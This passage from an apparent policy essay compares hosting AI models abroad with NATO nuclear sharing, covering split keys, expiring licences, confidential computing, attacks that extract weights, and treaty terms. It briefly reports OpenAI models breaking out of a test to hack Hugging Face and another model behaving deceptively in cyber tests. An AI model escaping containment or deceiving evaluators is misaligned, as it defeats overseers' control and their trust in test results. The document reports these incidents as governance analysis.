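Each state would run its own key service and check the attestation for itself. The leader would want to know that the software cannot leak the weights, and the host would want to know that it cannot send citizens' data abroad. Both would send their key shares only to the protected memory, where the software would combine them.

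The leader's firm created the key and knows the whole of it, so the host would have to check that the approved software accepts only the two shares and not a complete key from the leader. The firm also has the original weights and can run them at home. The host's share controls only the copy on its own soil, just as Britain's Thor keys had no effect on American missiles elsewhere.

A split key also loses its effect once the software has joined the shares, at least until the next restart. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer-lasting control, in which AI chips would run certain tasks only with a valid licence. The rules could require several governments to all sign that licence. This control fails if someone defeats the chip that enforces it, whereas a split key protects the stored file whatever happens to the hardware.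 A careful leader and host would probably use both.

The table assumes a split key, a licence that expires, and hardware that works as intended.

| Action | Leader alone | Host alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start the model in the host country | No | No |
| Stop it at once | Not reliably, if the host runs the site | Yes, by cutting the power |
| Stop it at the next renewal | Yes | Yes |
| Keep it running after the licence expires | No | No |
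| Install a new version | No | No |
| Read the host's requests | No | Yes, where they enter its own network |
| Copy the weights | Yes, it already has them | No |
| Run the same model elsewhere | Yes | No |

The second key would let the host reject a new version of the model and keep the old one, at least until the licence ran out, which it cannot do if it can only cut the power. If a foreign company operated the data centre, the host could also prevent it from starting a model and would not have to send in the police to do so. Italy had no such means of enforcing its promised say over the bombs that American crews would deliver.

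But the host of an AI model needs the service to keep running more than it needs a veto. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that a secure computer might guarantee: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the work) and availability. Confidential computing offers the first two. A second key would slightly reduce availability, since it adds another party who can refuse.

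### Permission that runs out

The leader cannot rely on a stop command, because the host controls the cables and can block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that the authority has to keep renewing. If the host blocks all messages, it also blocks the renewals, and the licence expires.

Commercial systems come close to this. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* prescribes tests in which a model whose supplier has disabled the key fails to decrypt when the machine boots or the service starts. Disabling the key would not necessarily stop a model already in memory. For that, the leader would also need software that shuts the model down after a set date, and a clock that the host cannot set back.

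Suppose, purely for illustration, that each licence lasts 30 days and the leader issues a new one on the day the old one expires. If the leader decides to refuse on a random day, the time left on the current licence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 days. The host therefore keeps its service for 15 days on average and 30 at most. The same reasoning works for any interval:

| Renewal interval (illustrative) | Average service after refusal | Longest service after refusal | Chance of no interruption if the refusal lasts 18 days |
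|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | None |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | None |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 40% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 80% |
| 365 days | About 6 months | 1 year | 95% |

The last column uses the length of the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. With 30-day licences, a host would have had a 40% chance of avoiding any interruption, and the average interruption would have been 5.4 days instead of 18. This assumes that local staff ran the machines, since an American operator would have had to switch them off at once.

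Longer licences give the host more security but make the leader wait longer to withdraw access. If the host's army starts using the model against a neighbour, or officers overthrow the government that signed the agreement, the leader might have to wait a month for the last licence to expire. With daily renewal, the leader could withdraw access almost immediately, but the host would have little more security than it gets from API access.

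The average of 15 days also makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a leader planning to refuse a renewal can choose when to do so. It could let the host expect a renewal and then withhold it on the last day, leaving the host no time to prepare.

Issuing licences early would largely solve this problem. If each licence lasts L days and the leader issues a new one every R days, the host keeps its service for at least L − R days after a refusal, at most L days, and L − R/2 on average. With 30-day licences issued every 15 days, the minimum rises from zero to 15 days, and the leader still waits at most 30 days for the service to end. If the leader issues a 30-day licence every day, the host has at least 29 days. This is much like a notice period, such as the six months in the Thor agreement, except that the hardware enforces it.

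The two governments could also bring in other states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a system in which several states must all approve any change to the rules on AI chips. One state could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign an extension of the rules, so they suggest letting a smaller number, such as a majority, extend them. This does not help when there are only two states, because a majority of two is both of them. With a third signatory, the host and the third state could keep the model running against the leader's wishes. The leader would agree to that only if it trusted the third state's judgement about when the model had become dangerous.

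All these figures hold only if the host can restart the model without help. Machines crash and need maintenance, and if the key service is in the leader's country, the leader can withhold the key at each restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for the key service: the developer's account with the cloud provider, a server the developer owns, or the protected memory of the machines that run the model. Only the last would let the host restart its machines during a dispute. It is hard to build because some protected machines have no permanent storage, so the key might have to stay in the memory of a machine that never shuts down. A complete power failure would then erase the key, and the host would have to ask the leader for another.

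### A model the host can run but not copy

A host might not accept any expiry date for a service its government depends on. Petrie and colleagues describe a version of what they call controlled deployment that has no expiry date. The leader's model would run on approved chips in another state's possession. That state could use the model privately and permanently, but could not copy it, change it or remove its safeguards.

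This would give the host much more control than NATO's hosts have ever had, since it could use the model whenever it liked. The leader would retain only the secrecy of the weights. A nuclear equivalent would be a bomb that an ally could arm by itself but could not take apart.

The leader would lose its means of withdrawal, and the built-in safeguards are a weak substitute because a chip cannot detect how people will use the results of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. They also warn that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release, when a permanent approval could not be revoked. A leader that cannot let a permission lapse also cannot use the threat of expiry to make the host install a security fix.

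The host's independence would not last for ever either, since the leader could refuse to approve new chips when the old ones wore out.

An expired licence could instead reduce the service without ending it. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "baseline" set of computations that a chip would always allow. For instance, the newest model might stop after 30 days while an older, less dangerous one kept running indefinitely. The host would have a worse model but could keep its offices working, and the leader could still withdraw the model that worried it most. This seems the most promising compromise, although Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

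### Why a running model is harder to guard than a locked warhead

A permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock inside a nuclear weapon, only delays someone who captures the weapon. Encrypted weights in storage are safer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that nobody can read strongly encrypted weights without the key. On that assumption, a host that seized the disks could not read the weights even after years of trying.

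A warhead is better protected than a running model. A bomb stays locked until someone is about to use it, which has never happened in Europe. A model's weights must be readable for as long as it runs, because the chip constantly calculates with them. Calculating with encrypted numbers is possible, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the methods were not mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed required. In the terms of the 1960 custody debate, starting a stored model is like taking a warhead out of its bunker and letting an aircraft take off with it.

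Specialists disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted there, and the hardware only controls which programs may read them, because encrypting that memory would slow the chip too much. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe unencrypted data in the chip's private memory. A government that relied on this protection would need to confirm with the manufacturer which description is correct, but either way the chip must have the unencrypted weights when it calculates.

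Attackers with physical access have already defeated commercial protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, that extracted secrets from protected machines. According to the paper, removing the weakness requires changes to the hardware, though machines in tightly guarded data centres are safer because an attacker has to reach them first. That safety depends on guards who want the protection to hold, and in a hosted deployment they may work for the government that the leader is worried about. American custodians had the same problem at NATO bases, where the host's troops controlled the gate.

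The suppliers do not claim full protection against physical attack. Nvidia's threat model excludes it, and the *Security Model* of Cohere, an AI company that sells a service of this kind, lists attacks by people with deep physical access among the remaining risks.

Running a model on many machines makes this worse, because a thief may need to compromise only one of them to extract the model, as Aarne and Petrie point out. If a host ran the same model on 1,000 protected machines, its engineers could concentrate on a single one. A captor who defeated one PAL would have one bomb, which American forces might recover, but nobody could be confident of recovering every copy of a stolen model.

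A leader could limit the damage from theft by hosting abroad only older models that it was about to replace. It could also split a large model across many chips so that no single chip held all of it, though a host that owned the whole cluster could try to collect the pieces.

### What is on sale and what is only proposed

Companies already sell some parts of a dual-key system, while others exist only on paper.

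| Part of the system | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, attestation and release of the key to approved machines | Sold |
| Large models running this way with little loss of speed | Demonstrated |
| Physical attacks on commercial protections | Demonstrated |
| Splitting a key into two shares | Established mathematics, but its use by two states for a hosted model is hypothetical |
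| AI chips that need licences signed by several governments | Proposed |
| Enclosures for AI chips that would resist a determined state | Proposed |
| Permanent use of a model that the host cannot copy | Proposed |

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the protection on three generations of its chips. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. Asad and Grunseid ran models on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with the protection switched on and then off. When answering requests, well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their output, while badly configured ones lost 30 to 40%. Training slowed by 10 to 13%, but this would not affect a host that only runs a finished model. Both work for a company called Confidential.ai, so they probably had an interest in a low figure. They also assumed that the protection was secure and measured only how much it slowed the machine.

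Security is the greater problem. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of protection for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 is for models dangerous enough to attract state-sponsored groups, and SL5 is for those that would attract the most capable states. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company had yet reached SL3. Companies may have improved since then, but a host government with the machines in its own building is much harder to defend against than a criminal gang.

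According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels require protected hardware that resists physical attack, an encryption key that originates in that hardware and stays there, and software that is fixed in advance, audited and signed. Current products can meet the software requirement, and engineers could meet the key requirement with some effort. Hardware does not qualify if its maker excludes physical attack from its guarantees. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists confidential computing for weights among the measures that laboratories and governments should adopt.

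Petrie and colleagues propose stronger hardware called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip, much as custodians can disable some nuclear weapons before an enemy captures a base. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building the second processor as a separate component or as part of another chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say a very high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve.

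The host would also have to trust the enclosure, and it might suspect the leader of hiding a way to switch the chips off early. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each make a security processor to the same specification, with the device locking if the processors' outputs did not match. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. This is the closest modern counterpart to the two keys on a Thor launch panel, but it would require the host, or a country it trusts, to make advanced security hardware, and few of the countries that want hosted AI could do that.

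Until such hardware exists, a leader that wants to keep custody of its best weights when they are hosted abroad will need people as well as encryption. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely on locks, seals that show tampering, sensors and cameras. The leader could also post its own guards inside the data centre and escort the host's technicians whenever they work on the machines.

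## Whether the nuclear pattern suits agreements on hosted AI

A leader could copy NATO's arrangement quite closely, with its own staff inside the data centre and the host's troops guarding the outside. But a model differs from a warhead in ways that matter to both sides. Some differences are reasons not to host a model at all, while others only require different clauses in the agreement.

### How a hosted model differs from a stored warhead

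A thief can copy a model's weights without limit, which nobody can do with a warhead. One leak also harms every other host, because they all rely on the same secret. If each host had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, ten hosts would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99¹⁰). NATO, by contrast, could open a seventh base without endangering the bombs at the other six. The added risk from each host weakens the case for hosting any model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because no agreement can reverse a leak.

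Models become outdated within months, which limits the damage from a theft. The thief would soon have a second-rate model, although it could still do whatever made it dangerous when it was new. Ageing also creates a risk for the host, because the leader can withdraw its help simply by not supplying the next version. The agreement would therefore have to specify how soon the host gets each new model.

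Ageing also limits which models are worth hosting. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about three months for some abilities and more than six months in general. If a leader hosted only year-old models, to reduce the harm from theft, the host could do as well with a free download. The models worth hosting are therefore better than the free ones but not too dangerous to send abroad. There may be few of them at any time, which for now weakens the case for hosting. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to try to stop companies from publishing their best models. If the agencies succeeded, more models would be worth hosting.

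Notice before suspension matters far more for hosted AI than it did for warheads, because governments would rely on the model every day. No ministry or hospital stopped working when the Jupiter missiles left Turkey, but a government that ran its tax office on a hosted model would be in trouble within hours of losing it. Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how countries without frontier models should buy access to them, that nobody can stockpile AI capability, so the government could not keep a reserve. Daily use does give the host one advantage, since it can see every day whether the leader is keeping its word, whereas nobody has ever tested the American promise to release the bombs.

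The custodian is also different. The sergeant who guarded a warhead took orders from the president and had no business of his own to run. A company guards the weights of a commercial model, and it can raise its prices, retire the model, go bankrupt or refuse certain customers. Its government can also order it to stop. A hosted service runs only while the company (C), the leader's government (G) and the host (H) all allow it:

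C ∧ G ∧ H

A contract with the company binds only C, as the order of June 2026 showed. Hosting is still possible, but the leader's government has to sign the agreement too.

AI models sometimes act in ways their operators did not intend, whereas warheads do nothing until someone arms them. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount how OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A hosted model could do something similar from the host's territory, and the victim might blame the host. The agreement would need rules on reporting such incidents and paying for the damage.

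Nuclear sharing was for allies, who feared the same enemy as the United States and relied on American protection, so they had good reason not to interfere with the bombs. AI exporters are also considering countries without a defence treaty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) recommends concentrating on treaty allies and on "critical swing states in the Global South". The United Arab Emirates, already a host, has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States. The case for hosting is weaker in such countries, because a government that does not depend on the United States for its defence has less to lose by trying to take the weights.

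### What an agreement would have to settle

An agreement between a leader and a host might include the following terms. The time limits are only illustrations.

| Subject | Possible term | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | The company holds the keys and keeps staff inside the site, and the host guards the outside | Yes, the stockpile agreements |
| Permitted uses | The host may use the model for anything except a short list of banned purposes | None |
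| Suspension | 90 days' notice, or an emergency halt that ends automatically after seven days | Partial: six months' notice to end the Thor agreement |
| Consultation | A standing committee of the leader and all its hosts, with the company present | Yes, the Nuclear Planning Group, but without a company |
| Host inspection | Inspectors acceptable to both sides check the software, data flows and incident records | None in nuclear sharing, some in arms control |
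| Exit | A year's notice, after which the leader destroys the keys and the host keeps its data | Partial: the removal of the bombs |

A list of permitted uses would be hard to write. A bomb has one use, so NATO could argue about when to use it without ever listing purposes. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the leader could check them only by reading the host's requests, which a foreign ministry or an army would not allow. The two sides might agree on software that screens requests inside the protected hardware and reports only attempts at banned uses. The software would make mistakes because it could not tell what a user meant to do with an answer.

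The suspension clause needs a limit that does not depend on the leader's own judgment. NATO's 1962 guidelines promised consultation if time and circumstances permitted, and the United States decided whether they did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests a mechanism that could be adapted. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten certain limits immediately, but the change would end after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. Thirty days is too long for a service in daily use. The American order of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so it would have ended before any approval was needed. With a seven-day limit, Washington would have had to justify the order to its hosts or lift it by 19 June.

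The US Department of Commerce would also have to license the hosted copy in advance and promise to suspend the licence only under this clause. A later administration could break that promise, but that would mean breaking an agreement with another government, which is a more serious step than sending a letter to a company.

Arms control provides a second model for the consultation body. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union created under START I, their 1991 treaty on cutting nuclear arsenals. The commission met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. It decided by consensus, in private, and settled a number of compliance disputes. A committee on hosted AI should probably include all the hosts, since a leak in one country would harm the rest. It could agree in peacetime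 on what would justify a suspension, much as the Nuclear Planning Group discussed nuclear policy before any war.

A hosted model handles the host's data all day, so the host has more reason to inspect it than NATO's hosts had to look inside a locked bomb. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider could plant weaknesses or manipulate a model's behaviour. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers a partial pattern, with inspectors approved by both sides and access to a suspected site within 24 hours. The host could also run its own test questions every week, which would show whether the supplier had quietly replaced the model with a weaker one, without revealing the weights.

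Ending a hosting agreement is easier than removing bombs in one respect, because the leader can make a well-encrypted copy of the model useless by destroying the key. It is harder if the host has paid to train a special version on its own medical or military records, because that version contains both the company's secrets and the host's. Nuclear sharing never produced anything that belonged to both sides, so an AI agreement would have to say in advance who keeps such a version or whether both must delete it.

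### How an AI non-proliferation treaty might treat hosting

Suppose governments promised, in a treaty modelled on Article I of the NPT, not to transfer advanced AI models, or control over them, to anyone. A leader could defend hosting with the reasoning the United States used in 1967. It could argue that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit, and that moving encrypted weights to a data centre abroad transfers neither the model nor control over it as long as the leader keeps the key.

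This reasoning is sound while the weights are in storage, but it fails once the host starts using the model. At Volkel, American custody also keeps the Dutch from using the bombs, so a rule about custody achieves the treaty's purpose. A host can use an AI model without having custody of it. If an official asks a hosted model to find a way into a neighbour's power grid and receives working code, the host has gained the dangerous capability even though no weights have moved. The American argument also delayed the handover of a bomb until a war in which the treaty would no longer apply. A hosted model involves no comparable handover, because the host benefits from it with every request.

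A ban on "transfer" would also not cover theft. A leading state could keep its promise not to hand over weights and still have them stolen, so the treaty would need to set a security standard too.

Whether hosting is acceptable therefore depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If the aim is to keep other states from copying or altering advanced models, hosting is compatible with the treaty and might help, since a host state that gets good service has less reason to build its own model. If the aim is to prevent dangerous uses, the location of the weights hardly matters, and the treaty would have to regulate API access as strictly as hosting.

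Published proposals mostly avoid the problem by controlling chips. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, under which members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a country until an international agency had approved its safeguards. Chips suit this purpose because each generation is soon out of date, which makes them hard to stockpile. A host would qualify by regulating its own data centres, whoever owned the models in them.

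The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims instead to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because they think it could cause human extinction. They quote Article I of the NPT beside their own first article, which is stricter because members would have to prevent dangerous development on their territory, rather than only promise not to help others with it. The draft would ban the largest training runs but let members keep running existing models at monitored sites. Monitoring would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, so every sizeable hosted deployment would come under inspection.

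Belfield also describes an American-led project in which allies would share the cost of training frontier models. Its terms on access can be compared with those of the draft treaty:

| | Belfield's allied project | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters of chips | In the United States for training | At monitored sites in member states |
| Use over a network | Open to participating states | Open to non-members too, unless members decide to ban it |
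| Weights | Licensed bodies in each participating state might receive them | No attempt to recall published weights, but a ban on retraining them on a large scale |
| Decisions | The United States, after consulting allies | The United States and China, by consensus |

Belfield compares sending weights to licensed bodies with shipping low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations, where inspectors check that nobody diverts it. In some ways fuel is a better comparison for hosted AI than a bomb, because a power station uses its fuel every day. But while inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors would have to watch the machines constantly.

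The draft treaty would also create a new risk for hosts, because it allows for chips that the governing council could disable remotely if it could not verify how a site was using them. The United States and China would then jointly control another off-switch for a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

### Selling American AI to allies

In the Foundation for American Innovation's report, Leicht and three co-authors argue that American companies will not supply the most important countries without help, because the companies may prefer richer customers or quick chip sales. They say the US government should therefore organise groups of exporters, address foreign worries about sovereignty and help with finance. The buyers would get better AI than they could build, and the United States would keep them from turning to China.

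In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three risks for buyers: the supplier might keep raising prices, ration its computing power in favour of more important customers, or cut the buyer off. Having several suppliers helps with the first two. To guard against a cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work, with suitable contracts. Close allies should also keep a developer such as the French company Mistral going as a fallback, even if its models are not the best.

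Extra suppliers add less security if they answer to the same government. Suppose that the company, its government and the host each have a 5% chance of stopping the service in a given year, independently of one another, and that the host can switch suppliers at once. The chance of a year without interruption is then:

| Suppliers | Chance of an uninterrupted year (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| One American company | 86% |
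| Two American companies | 90% |
| Two companies under different governments | 94% |

A fallback developer in Europe is therefore worth more than a second American contract, provided that the developer is independent. American policy could reduce that independence. According to the Atlantic Council, the US export programme includes a "national champions" initiative, which would combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. This would help those companies grow but might also expose them to the same American orders.

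Leicht also makes the main objection to relying on exports. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, Leicht (2026) observes that Washington cut off its allies as a side effect of domestic policy, without seriously considering them. Leicht concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI under such an administration, though access deals remain the best option for now. Better contracts would not have prevented the shutdown. The export report appeared four months before the shutdown, and a buyer reading it today should want the suspension clause settled first.

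### Data centres at home and a switch abroad

Forethought, a research group, wants "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to build secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the companies' best models. Having computers abroad would strengthen the companies' position against their own government. Countries that use a lot of AI would also be costly to lose as customers.

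This gives the companies a reason to keep the service going, but the US government may not share it. The June order would have reached a copy abroad as well. But a data centre at home gives the host something to bargain with, because it could seize the chips and run a different model on them, unless the chips themselves needed a foreign licence. It could not arm the bombs if it seized a vault at Büchel. Leicht estimates in *The Moonshot* that a newcomer would pay $275–300 billion for 5–6 gigawatts of data centres, or roughly $50 billion a gigawatt. If American companies owned the chips at a one-gigawatt site, they could lose tens of billions of dollars in a seizure. The host could use this threat only once, since nobody would sell it any more chips.

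The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have another kind of leverage, because they make chips, or the machines and materials for them, that American AI companies need. But stopping these exports would take months or years to have its full effect, whereas the United States can end access to a model in an afternoon. Forethought fears that a superintelligent AI might eventually let the United States do without its allies altogether. At that stage, Forethought wants the allies to have "kill switches" on data centres in the United States, so that they could destroy the data centres if Washington broke its promise.

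The proposal is right that a second key in the host's data centre gives the host no hold over the copies kept in the United States. NATO hosts had no such hold over weapons there either. But the United States would be unlikely to give foreign governments the means to wreck its most valuable industry. The threat would also be hard to believe, because an ally that carried it out would end its own hopes of access and might start a war. A less destructive version would use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence, but it would still give allies a veto over much of the American economy.

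Forethought also says that middle powers need a credible alternative supplier, and that China is the only candidate. They could threaten to sell their chips and chip-making machines to China if Washington refused them access. A country that carried out the threat would depend on China instead, probably without the kind of alliance that makes American promises somewhat believable. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside the political mainstream, and that stronger middle powers could make war more likely and dangerous technologies harder to control.

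### A frontier model of their own

Abecassis and colleagues reject hosting as a long-term answer. In their view, a country becomes dependent if it imports AI and weak if it doesn't. They propose that middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", pool their money, computers and researchers to train frontier models. Members would have guaranteed access to the models. The talent exists, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

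Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add a reason unrelated to supply, which is that access to a model gives a country no say in how its developer trains and tests it. They note that the UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5, which Europe had been anxious to obtain, behave deceptively in cyber tests in July. A joint project would let its members make the decisions about training and testing, although Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that this would not automatically make it safer. Their post is not independent support for the plan, because Hatz also helped write the blueprint.

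A joint AI project would avoid the problem that defeated NATO's Multilateral Force, whose members could not agree on who would decide to launch a shared missile. Models are easy to copy, which makes custody difficult but would let each member of an AI partnership run its own copy of the finished model without a vote on each use. The members would still have to vote on what to train and when a model was safe enough to use.

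Cost is the main objection. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028 and the leading training run $6.6 billion. These figures cover only one cluster and one run, and a laboratory also needs many experiments. Leicht estimates that a whole programme would cost about $500 billion over four years, including some three million advanced chips. This is a rough guess, as Leicht says, but it is probably closer to what governments would have to pay. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States. Data centres in several countries can now share a training run, but nobody has shown that the newest methods work for the largest models.

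The project would also need American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges. This dependence is less urgent, because chips that have already arrived normally keep working after an export ban. Leicht expects Washington to pressure the members or offer some of them better terms to leave. Britain, Japan and South Korea seem unlikely to join reliably, partly because they need American security guarantees. The same would apply to the countries that host American bombs, which would have to consider their reliance on American nuclear protection before helping to build a rival to American AI.

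### The case against nuclear comparisons

Other writers think nuclear arrangements are a poor model for governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology's most important use is in weapons. AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium, since smugglers have moved advanced chips into China and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. And even the crudest atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually as it improves. The article recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as models instead. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) had already argued that the technologies were too different for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy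 Agency to work.

These are strong arguments against trying to stop the spread of AI in general, but weaker ones against hosting agreements, which only have to protect one company's model in a particular building. A supplier can do that even if many other models are available for download. But a host that can download other models has less reason to accept foreign guards and inspectors, so the critics' second point still counts against hosting agreements, though not in the way they intended.

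*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that many use that history to describe strategic problems or to warn of policies that fail, and neither purpose requires the technologies to be very similar. Hatz selected works that drew such lessons, so the review was bound to find some value in drawing them. The review still supports one reply to the critics, which is that a vague promise of consultation can fail for an AI host in the same way as for a NATO member, however different the technologies are.

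### What a leader could offer China

The United States never offered nuclear sharing to the Soviet Union, which had its own weapons and was the country sharing was meant to deter. China is in a similar position in AI. It trains advanced models itself, so it would gain little from hosting American ones except a chance to attack the hardware that protects them. Belfield considers a joint project with China unworkable and undesirable, partly because of the risk of espionage.

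China would also have reason to suspect the offer. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. If China used American models while Washington held the keys, the arrangement would lock in the American lead.

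Sharing the protective technology might be easier than sharing models, but only for the simple parts. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies requires close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. The United States could explain to anyone how to split a key, because the mathematics is already published, but showing Chinese engineers how a protected chip resists attack could help them defeat it.

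The two governments do share some interests. Both would suffer if criminals stole a dangerous model from a poorly guarded data centre in a third country. They could agree on minimum security for any advanced model that either of them hosts abroad, without giving each other access to anything. The NPT rested on a similar interest, shared by rivals, in limiting the spread of weapons to others. Belfield suggests that an allied AI project could show China edited risk assessments and test results, to reassure it that no surprise attack was coming.

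Scher and colleagues go much further, with a draft treaty under which medium-sized training runs anywhere in the member states would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This resembles the Thor launch panel, where two officers each held a key, except that the two parties would be rivals and would control the training of a model, not its use. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

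The later history of START shows how such an arrangement could end. By early 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues, Russia had not met the United States in the successor to the START commission since October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, and in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty. Both countries said they would still keep to the warhead limits, which each could do without the other's help. But if Chinese inspectors walked out of an American data centre, nobody would be left to give the second approval for training. The United States would probably continue training without permission rather than stop.
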